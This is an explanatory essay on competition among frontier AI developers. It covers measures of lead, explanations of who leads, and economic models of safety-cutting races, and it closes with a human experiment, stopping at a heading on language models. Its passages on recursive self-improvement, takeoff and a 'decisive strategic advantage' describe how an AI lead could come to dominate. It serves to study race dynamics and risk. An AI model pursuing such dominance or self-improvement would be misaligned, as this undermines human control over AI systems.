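# Racing among AI developers: secrecy, replication, takeoff speed and who leads

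## What it means to lead in AI, and what might decide who does

A few companies compete to build the most capable AI systems. The most capable models at a given date are called the frontier, and the companies that build them are called frontier developers. Many smaller firms follow them, some with a tenth of the money and models that are nearly as good. Whether one company can get ahead of the rest and stay there has become a pressing question, because many researchers expect AI systems to take over much of the work of building better ones. A head start of a few months might then matter far more than it usually does in the software business, though it might matter very little if rivals can copy whatever the leader does.

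OpenAI was founded in 2015, and its backers include Microsoft and SoftBank. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. Amazon and Google were to together hold a non-voting 28.4% stake in Anthropic after its stock-market listing in November 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Google DeepMind grew out of a London start-up founded in 2010, which Google bought in 2014. Meta funds its own models, and xAI, which Elon Musk started in 2023, now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX. Smaller developers include Mistral AI, founded in France in 2023, and several in China. The hedge fund High-Flyer finances DeepSeek, founded in 2023. Alibaba has its own Qwen team and has also invested in Moonshot, founded in 2023, and MiniMax, founded in 2021. Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019.

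### What goes into a frontier model

A developer first trains a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. It then trains the model on narrower material, such as examples of good answers and problems with checkable solutions, which the model learns to solve by trial and error. Enough of this second kind of training produces a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024.

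All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models. Researchers count training compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a large model takes more than 10<sup>24</sup> of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the industry, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, artificial training data and basic research. Most of the money therefore goes to finding out what works, and a company that could learn this from someone else might avoid much of that expense. A fast follower is a company that reproduces a leader's advance soon after it appears and at lower cost.

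How much work a developer can skip depends on which ingredients it can get. Anyone with the money and the permits can buy or rent compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget, and that SpaceX rents spare capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. But nobody can copy a data centre, and American export controls keep Chinese firms from openly buying the best chips.

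Some training data is public text that anyone can collect, but developers also pay for or generate a good deal more. A strong model's answers are excellent training data too, and a rival can get them by becoming a customer. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. (Strictly, the word means training on the stronger model's full probabilities for every possible output, which an outside customer rarely sees.) Developers try to prevent it. Anthropic said that its November 2026 models had its strongest protections yet against distillation, according to Goel in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*. Some developers have no such outputs to protect because they publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

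Methods are the ingredient a company can most easily hide, but also the easiest for others to take. They include the design of the network, the order of training stages, and the many tricks that make a training run succeed. Researchers gossip, change employers, and work backwards from what a company has announced. Economists call knowledge that reaches others without payment a spillover. The richest companies offer researchers the highest salaries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the pay of a junior research scientist at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American figure is about double even after adjusting for living costs. A company that hires a rival's researcher gets some of the rival's methods too, even if the researcher's contract forbids sharing them.

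### Three things people mean by "ahead"

News reports often call a company the leader because it has the most revenue or the most users. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX and credited its early attention to business customers. Investors seemed to agree. Anthropic was valued at about $2 trillion on its first day of trading that November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

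A company can lead in that sense without having the best released model. In September 2026, between those two events, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score of any model in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The ranking varied by task, with Astra well ahead in mathematics and Fable 5.1 ahead in software engineering by 167 to 164.

A company could also lead by having the best internal model, which outsiders may not know about. Developers finish a model some time before they announce it, and they can keep the strongest one for themselves or for chosen customers. They can also release a model in versions with different levels of access. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* explains that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, both from November 2026, are the same underlying model.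 The public gets Fable, which has safeguards that limit work on cybersecurity and biology, while only vetted organisations get Mythos. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's word about an unreleased one. The unreleased model may matter more, though, because a company can use it for its own research long before customers see it.

The question of whether a developer can get and stay ahead concerns these two leads in capability, released and internal. Market share matters indirectly, as a source of money for compute. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. Capability also affects market share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called the quarter's growth disappointing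 by the company's standards and partly blamed how its models compared with the competition.

### Months and points

A lead is how far one developer is ahead of another, and a lag is the same gap from the follower's side. It can be measured in months, as the time since the leader had what the follower has now, or in capability, as how much better the leader's model is today. People mix up these two measures, but when the speed of progress changes, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger or smaller gap in capability.

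For capability the handiest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which combines a model's results on many standard tests, called benchmarks, into a single score. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150. A score on its own therefore means nothing, but differences do mean something, and a gain of ten points is supposed to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Converting between the two kinds of lead takes one line:

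lead in points = points of progress per year × lead in months ÷ 12

The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's fit to the record-setting models. If we round that to 15, a follower that is 5 points behind is four months behind. If progress then tripled to 45 points a year, a follower that stayed four months behind would be 15 points behind, while one that stayed 5 points behind would be only about six weeks behind.

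Whether a lead stays fixed in months or in capability depends on why the follower trails. Some delays come from work that takes a certain amount of time. Even a company that fully understood a rival's method on the day of release would need a new training run, for which Epoch AI allows three months. If such delays stay the same length, faster progress widens the gap in capability even though the follower remains the same number of months behind. This has already happened on a smaller scale. Before reasoning models, models improved by 6 points a year, so a four-month lead was worth 2 points. At the more recent rate of 14 points a year, the same lead is worth nearly 5.

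It is harder to say what a gap of 5 or 15 points means in practice. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If that still holds (and it may not), a 15-point lead means tasks eight times as long. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, which is wider than the 5-point gap in the example. And developers can tune their models to the benchmarks. Open-weight developers seem to do this more aggressively, so the index may make some followers look closer to the leader than they are.

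### Four explanations

Four claims about what determines who leads run through the debate. Each could be false.

1. Secrecy decides. The methods behind an advance stay private long enough for the company that found them to build a lasting lead.
2. Replication decides. Rivals copy every important advance so quickly that no lead survives.
3. Takeoff speed decides. Once AI does the research, a short lead compounds before anyone can catch up.
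4. Compute decides. The company with the most computing power ends up ahead, and the other three factors are secondary.

If secrecy decides who leads, a follower with as much compute as the leader should still trail, and should catch up suddenly when a method leaks, or when someone publishes it or takes it to a new employer. Followers should also have fallen further behind as the large companies stopped publishing their methods. The claim would be doubtful if competitors kept rebuilding unpublished methods from hints. They have done so at least once, when several developers built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing its first, though OpenAI had revealed little about how it worked.

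If followers can replicate the leader's work, their lags should be short and stay short, however much the leader spends and however little it discloses. Followers should also be able to skip most of the leader's experiments. The leader's first success may be half the help they need, since it proves that the result is possible and worth their money. But a company that only copies can catch up without ever taking the lead. Epoch AI raises two further difficulties for this explanation. Large developers also learn from small ones, especially when the small ones publish their weights. And MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which would be strange if they could simply copy the leader's findings.

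The takeoff claim is hard to test because it is about the future. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and estimates of its length run from weeks to many years. It is supposed to be driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more of it. The extreme outcome is what the literature calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. At least one developer appears to be counting on recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" in this way, together with a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. But a prospectus is written to sell shares, and a plan is not evidence that recursive self-improvement will work.

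If the takeoff claim is right, the capability gap between companies should widen as AI does more of the research, even if the ratio of their compute stays the same. The gap between a company's released models and the ones it uses internally should probably widen too. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged the gains from AI-assisted research "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", so the absence of a runaway leader up to then is weak evidence for or against the claim. Stronger evidence against it would be a company that automated much of its research without its lead growing.

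Compute gives the clearest prediction of who leads. Developers' ranking by capability should roughly match their ranking by computing power, and a company's position should change some time after its share of the world's compute does. Epoch AI defends a version of this view. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI considers whether better ideas, copying or distillation could make up a tenfold difference. It finds distillation the most promising, perhaps reducing the compute needed several-fold, but concludes that compute-poor companies probably can't close the whole gap. It acknowledges that the evidence is limited. The best American and Chinese models haven't always been the ones with the most training compute. DeepSeek's R1 also came close to matching OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, though it took an estimated 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>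 FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> for o1.

Even if the ranking of companies by compute matched their ranking by model quality, that would not show that compute put the leaders ahead. Companies with good models attract customers and investors and use the money to buy more compute, so the compute may be as much a result of the lead as its cause. The four claims are also compatible. A company needs compute to run the experiments that produce secrets, and it will need compute to run the AI researchers that the takeoff argument relies on.

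Much of the readily available evidence fits more than one of these explanations. If followers trail by about the same number of months year after year, the replication explanation is that copying takes that long, and the compute explanation is that the ratio of computing power has not changed much. Epoch AI weakly favours the second explanation for Chinese developers. Telling the explanations apart requires cases in which one factor changed while the others stayed roughly constant, such as a method suddenly becoming public or a company's compute growing much faster than its rivals'. The American boom in data-centre construction may provide such a case. If it leaves Chinese developers with a much smaller share of the world's compute and their lag does not grow, that will be good evidence against the compute explanation.

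## Formal models of a race between unequal developers

Economists began to model research races mathematically in the late 1970s, mostly with patents in mind. In the patent models, several firms spend money on the same invention, the first to finish gets the patent, and the others get nothing. AI differs because a company that finishes second can still sell its AI model. But the patent models show in a simple way how well a small firm can do against a large one, and people who model AI races have borrowed many parts of them.

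### Small firms in a patent race

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, treated research as a kind of lottery. A firm spends some money and gets a constant chance of making the discovery in each month, and a firm that spends more gets a better chance. Its chance of winning the race is then a fraction:

chance of winning = the firm's own success rate ÷ the sum of all firms' success rates

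A small firm's chance of beating a larger rival depends on how quickly the returns to spending diminish. Suppose the large firm spends ten times as much as its only rival. If success rates rise in proportion to spending, the small firm wins one race in eleven. If they rise with the square root of spending, perhaps because firms try their best ideas first, the large firm's success rate is only about 3.2 times its rival's, and the small firm wins nearly one race in four.

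No firm can be ahead in this lottery, because one that has worked for five years has the same chance of succeeding next month as one with the same budget that started yesterday. That might be about right for a search that depends on one lucky idea, but it is a poor description of work that builds on accumulated data, chips and know-how.

In Loury's model, more rivals make the discovery come sooner, although each firm spends less because its own chance of winning is smaller. Loury's firms commit all their money at the start. In 1980 Tom Lee and Louis Wilde modelled firms that pay as they go and stop when somebody wins, and found that each spends more when it has more rivals. AI developers do some of both, since they invest in data centres years ahead and also rent compute as they need it. Also in 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that competition can push research faster than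 is good for society, because a firm that speeds up ignores what its rivals lose.

A second debate concerns whether the established firm or the newcomer tries harder. In a review of the field, the economist Gilbert traces it back to Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that large firms were a more stable base for research. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and that if a newcomer wins the next patent, they will share the market and earn 40 each. The monopolist would lose 60 a year if the newcomer won, while the newcomer would gain only 40. Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that the monopolist will therefore outbid the newcomer and keep its monopoly. Jennifer Reinganum replied a year later with a model in which nobody knows when the discovery will come and the new product completely replaces the old one. The monopolist keeps earning until somebody succeeds, so its own research would end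 that income sooner. The newcomer has no existing income to lose, so it spends more on research.

Gilbert and Newbery's argument fits AI best if more compute predictably produces better models, since a leading developer can then outspend a small one and has good reason to. Reinganum's argument fits an unpredictable leap that makes existing models obsolete, and it implies a better chance for the small firm, although the first reasoning models came from OpenAI, not a newcomer. Her argument is also weaker when several large companies compete. If OpenAI held back a better model to protect sales of its current one, it would probably lose those sales to Anthropic or Google anyway.

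Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole introduced leads into the theory in 1983. In their model, firms race to complete a fixed amount of work, and each can see the other's progress. If costs are equal, a firm that is slightly ahead can match any burst of effort by its rival and still finish first. The rival foresees this and drops out, because anything it spent would be wasted. The leader can then slow down to whatever pace suits it. Even a tiny lead therefore ends the race, unless the follower can leapfrog, either by overtaking before the leader notices or by making a discovery that carries it past several steps at once. If either is possible, a follower that is close enough stays in, and both firms work hard.

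The model implies that a small AI developer has no chance if it openly follows the leader's path, but might have one if it works in secret or tries a different method. Frontier developers hide their methods to protect a lead, but in this model hiding progress helps the follower, because the leader can't respond to progress it doesn't know about. Small AI developers have stayed in the race, which might be because they hope to leapfrog the leader, or because second or fifth place in AI still brings in customers, as it never does in a patent race.

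### A lead that pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race for a prize that might be dangerous, a possibility none of the economists above had to consider. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and a team can go faster by skipping precautions. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

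Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and with e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by D. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. To beat a leader whose safety level is s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − D. Its expected payoff would then be about s − D, since that is the chance of its project succeeding. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is the better choice only when s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader can therefore afford this much safety and no more:

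leader's safety = D ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but it has no reason to, because it values the leader's success half as much as its own. A 40% chance of the leader succeeding is therefore worth as much to it as a 20% chance of succeeding itself. If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the second team could win with a safety of almost 0.3. It would then overtake, because letting the leader win would be worth only 0.25 to it. A lead of 0.4 would let the leader raise its safety to 0.8. Reducing enmity to 0.2 instead would let the leader take every precaution.

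In this version of the race, the most capable team always wins, and no team overtakes another in equilibrium. The model shows that a leader can give up some of its lead to improve safety. Because it rules out overtaking, it can't be used to judge whether a lead will last.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when teams know less about one another. They let each team draw its capability at random from between 0 and a number µ. When µ is large, differences in capability swamp anything a team could gain by cutting corners. When µ is small, cutting corners can win the race. Putting e = 0.5 into their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

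| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

The race is safest in every case when teams don't know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this described AI research fairly well in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A team in that position picks one safety level to suit an average race. Once teams know each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut its safety. Close races are common, and more so with more teams, which is why the bottom row gets worse as teams are added. The average gap between the top two teams is a third of the range of capabilities with two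 teams, but only a sixth with five.

In the middle row, each team knows only its own capability and takes risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With µ = 5 that is rare, and it gets rarer as teams are added, so the risk falls from 3% to 1%. When µ is small, however, private knowledge is even more dangerous than public knowledge. Information therefore raises the risk compared with complete ignorance, but whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on the circumstances. Today's developers are probably nearest the bottom row for released models and nearer the middle row for models they keep to themselves.

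### Two answers about publication

Publishing a method can change who is ahead as well as reveal it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom takes openness to mean releasing code and ideas continuously and as promptly as practicable. He expects the short-term effects to be mostly good, but he worries about the time when advanced AI arrives. Openness about code, science and perhaps capability could bring competitors closer together, and a developer might then be unable to win while using any safety method that slows development or reduces performance. He thinks openness about safety methods and an organisation's goals, however, is plausibly good in the long term as well.

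The formula for the leader's safety gives the same result. If publication cuts the lead in the example from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises from 60% to 80%. If publication removes the lead, the leader takes no precautions.

Gan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*: if every lab published all its capability findings at once, the labs would slow down to the pace they would have chosen jointly.

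In Gan's model each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on capability research. More research gets it through the takeoff sooner, which brings its profits forward and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. More research also raises the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's business. Each lab therefore asks whether one more month of delay is worth it. Let V be the amount by which a month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which for small values is close to the probability of catastrophe. A racing lab accepts the month only if

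V ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, and r is the cost of waiting a month for profits. κ is the strength of the contest, meaning how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term contains N because a lab bears only 1/N of the danger its speed creates but keeps the whole benefit of finishing early. The second term is what a lab can take from its rivals by finishing before them.

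With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at one half. The first term is then 0.75% and the second 7.5%, so a racing lab refuses any delay that reduces the hazard by less than about 8.3% a month. Labs that decided together would accept a delay that reduced it by as little as 0.25% a month, because one of them gets the prize whatever speed they choose.

If every lab publishes all its research immediately, both reasons to hurry disappear. The labs share one frontier, so a lab that does more research advances its rivals equally and can't improve its odds of winning, which eliminates the second term. Its research also changes the timing and the danger for everyone in the same proportion, which removes the N from the first term. Only r remains, as it would under joint control.

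Both arguments involve rivals drawing level, but they differ on what a lab can do then. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it can win by cutting safety slightly, so a tie is the most dangerous position. In Gan's model, no lab can win, because every finding reaches every rival immediately. Gan also fixes the share of compute each lab uses for safety at 5%, which rules out Bostrom's fear that a lab will drop a precaution to get ahead. The labs in Gan's model all have the same compute. If unequal developers published their findings, the one with the most chips could still finish first.

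Gan names three ways in which real publication would fall short of this ideal: findings come out after a delay, labs keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals also read what is published. Each of the first two restores part of the prize for being ahead, as does the time a follower needs to train a new model that uses the finding. Since no company publishes everything immediately, Bostrom's conclusion looks like the better guide to the partial openness that companies might adopt. Gan's conclusion is better read as a condition that publication would have to meet before it slowed anyone down.

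Bostrom and Gan are closer on how openness affects research. Bostrom notes that a rule requiring openness could reduce research spending, because companies would find it harder to profit from their own ideas. Labs in Gan's model slow down for much the same reason. Bostrom lists this effect among the possible costs of openness, in a passage about the medium term, when he expects faster progress to be beneficial. In Gan's model, however, the slowdown saves the labs. Bostrom also gives reasons why companies would keep investing: copying takes time, so the originator can use an idea before its rivals do; doing original research helps a company understand other people's; and good researchers prefer employers who let them publish. These incentives would also work against the slowdown in Gan's model, since a lab could still gain something for itself by doing more research than its rivals.

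### Gan's numbers and the White House Accord

In Gan's calibration, the takeoff is the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. It lasts 18 months if three labs race, but would last 69 months under a common rule on research shares. The probability of catastrophe is 75% with the race and 6% with the rule.

Gan presents these figures as illustrations. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. Gan therefore assumed the speed of the race, and only the comparison with the rule is a result of the model. That result is rather extreme, because the rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute. The labs still finish because Gan assumes their compute doubles every six months whatever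 they do, a nearly 3,000-fold increase over 69 months. Companies that had almost stopped improving their models might struggle to pay for that growth. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the takeoff would take 30 months and the risk would be 47%.

The results also depend on other assumptions. With two labs instead of three, the race takes nearly 28 months and carries a 53% risk, and with four or five it takes under 15 months and carries an 81% risk. In the main case, most of the labs' wish to race comes from the contest between them, which accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the rule, averaged over two ways of calculating it. The contest accounts for 44% in a milder case, where Gan sets the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25%. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes labs settle on spending half their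 compute on research, so the calibration fails for the fast takeoffs that some people expect.

In Gan's model, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. That is a modest gain for a year's lead, but the same caution applies here. The result depends on the value of κ, which Gan chose without estimating it from market data.

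If one of the three labs slowed down on its own, cutting its research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction that the rule would bring.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models and a team to check that the controls work, appoint an outside auditor, and form a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not mention the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

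The audits might still reduce the risk by getting labs to work harder on safety. Gan considers what would happen if every lab raised the share of its compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, but the labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, which would use all the rest. The same increase in safety work under a common rule would reduce the risk to 4%.

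This result follows almost directly from how Gan set up the labs' choices. In the model only payoffs affect speed, so an agreement that leaves the payoffs alone can't affect it. An auditor who found a serious fault and persuaded a company to stop a training run would slow that company down, but the model doesn't include this possibility, and Gan says that the model can't measure how well the monitoring would work. The result is therefore a good reason not to expect the accord to remove the incentive to race, but weaker evidence that the accord will have no effect on speed.

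### Firms that can see and respond

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, and Gan's labs pick a fixed research share. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety work advances at a constant pace g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. The firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits only when the best model exceeds what safety work can handle. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

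The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because either would do better by racing whatever the other did. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, keeping to the pace of safety work is still an equilibrium, but racing without limit no longer is. Between these two thresholds, either outcome can occur. In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

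Firms in the middle range would both prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead that slows down and lets its rival catch up, but the rival still doesn't slow down. The firm ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make racing the better choice against a rival that will never slow down.

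In the cooperative outcome of this model, the leader holds back while the follower rushes to catch up, and then they advance together. The leader gives up its lead deliberately, because a follower that has caught up also has a reason to slow down. If both firms race instead, the lead never changes, but only because Fudenberg and Koh assume that both have the same top speed.

The model also includes a detection lag. Each firm keeps a new model private for a period L before releasing it, so its rival's information is always out of date. A firm that abandons the safe pace for top speed gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival finds out, where g is the safe pace as a fraction of top speed. If the safe pace is half of top speed and models stay private for six months, the lead is three months of full-speed work. The rival can then race too, but it never closes the gap.

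A longer lag therefore makes cheating more tempting. The firms can't keep to a safe pace at any lag when the danger is low, but they can at any lag when it is high enough. At levels in between, they can do so only if the lag is below a certain limit. Racing remains a possible outcome at every level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before release, for instance by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company.

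This seems to contradict the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models differ in what developers can do with information. Armstrong and colleagues' teams can use it only to adjust a single decision about safety, so a leader who learns that a rival is close cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a rival that speeds up, so being observed gives a firm a reason not to speed up. Real developers make many decisions over several years, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better. But some decisions, such as whether to release a particular AI system this week, look more like the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

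*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), by the same two economists, studies a harsher situation in which a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger comes from developing more powerful technology rather than from having it. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race always ends between the point where a monopolist would stop and a later point where a firm would stop even if it believed, too optimistically, that its rival was about to stop advancing and let it pull ahead. Neither firm goes beyond the later point, because each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and have no reason to continue.

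Delays in detection can remove this reassurance. If news of a stop takes too long to arrive on average, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, though in other equilibria they stop. If the news arrives fast enough, and profits and risk meet certain conditions, the firms always stop eventually. They may go past the second point because each would rather be the last to stop, but the average overshoot shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

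Trust also affects the outcome when each firm suspects that its rival might be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm at middling levels of trust, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Even faster detection solves this problem, since a firm that stops first can count on its rival to respond quickly.

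### Assumptions that only evidence can supply

In each of these models, whether a leader stays ahead depends on an assumption the modeller chose. Loury chose how effectively spending produces discoveries. In the 1983 model, a small lead is decisive if the firms can see each other's progress and have equal costs, but much less decisive if the follower can leapfrog. Armstrong and colleagues drew the lead at random, Gan picked the value of a head start, and Fudenberg and Koh fixed the firms' top speeds and the detection lag. None of these choices came from an AI company's records. The models can therefore show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that any real developer will keep or lose its lead.

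The recent models are also of little use for studying very unequal developers. Gan's labs are identical, and Fudenberg and Koh's firms differ only in their progress so far. No firm in these models has ten times a rival's compute, as Anthropic does in the real industry. The models also omit fast followers, since a firm can't learn from the one ahead of it except in Gan's case of complete publication. In the real industry, know-how leaks out gradually, as it does in a separate model of how advances pass from leader to follower.

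Companies respond to the risk they believe in, so Fudenberg and Koh's result for low hazards implies that two firms that think the danger is small will race even if they are wrong. Estimates of the danger vary widely. Gan's main case assumes 75%, while surveys that Gan cites put the median estimate among AI researchers at 5 to 10%, though they asked a broader question that was not tied to a full-speed takeoff. A model with several equilibria also does not determine which one real companies would end up in.

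Some of the behaviour these models predict is observable. A leader with a close rival should take fewer precautions than one with a comfortable lead, and a follower too far behind to catch up should spend less on research or give up. Researchers can test both predictions in experiments with human players and, less conclusively, against the companies' own records.

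## Experiments and company records on behaviour when ahead or behind

In the formal models, the team with the most reason to cut corners is either a weak one or a leader with a close rival, depending on what the teams know about one another. Evidence of how people behave in practice comes from games in which players race for money and from the promises and decisions of AI companies.

### A race for two pounds

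In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had each run one of two companies in a technology race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. The average age was about 28, and 44% of the players came from South Africa.

In every round, the two players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players also earned points each round: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and otherwise 2.4 for the player who chose Unsafe and 0.6 for the other. Each player then saw the rival's choice and progress. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the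 end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

Only a winner paid for choosing Unsafe. The winner, or both players in a tie, might suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. A player who lost the race kept the points from the rounds, no matter how many risks they had taken.

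Under these rules, taking a little risk raises a player's expected score, and taking a lot lowers it. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the race with a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and get 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect only about 7.

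After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of each player's taste for gambling would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. They then searched 2,888 decisions for other patterns, so their findings about leads and rivals still need confirming with new players.

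The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. Suppose a player had chosen Safe in the last round, was level in the race, and would normally choose Unsafe half the time. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the figure rose to about 65%. Falling behind had a smaller effect. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, being one step behind raised 50% to about 57%. (One step is the gap that opens when one company chooses Unsafe twice and the other doesn't.)

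The effect of lagging is also fragile. It is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048) if the analysis accounts for each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) otherwise. The estimate applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, and the fitted coefficients imply a different effect after rounds with other choices. In the table, odds means the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe.

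| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe, per step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | up 34% |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | up 8% |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | down 16% |
| Both chose Unsafe | down 19% |

Both players chose Safe in well under half of the rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han found no clear effect of position when they estimated a single effect across all rounds, and the estimate leaned towards leaders taking more risks. Their title therefore overstates their evidence. The evidence for an effect of the rival's last move is stronger, but the estimated effect shrinks by more than half and falls just short of significance (p = 0.057) when the analysis gives each pair its own baseline level of risk-taking. Some of the apparent imitation may come from pairs that settled early into a shared habit.

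The game shows that people will take risks to keep up with a rival even when the prize is a couple of pounds. It is much weaker evidence about firms, which have boards, investors, regulators and reputations. A trailing player in the game faces a setback only if the gamble succeeds and they win, so they have little to lose by gambling. But a catastrophe caused by advanced AI would also hit the companies that lost the race. Players also couldn't negotiate, copy each other's methods or drop out, so the game can't test the prediction that a follower who is too far behind gives up.

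Also, players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, not by random assignment, so comparing leaders with followers partly means comparing bold people with cautious ones. An experiment that gave a randomly chosen player a head start would avoid this problem.

### Language models in the same race

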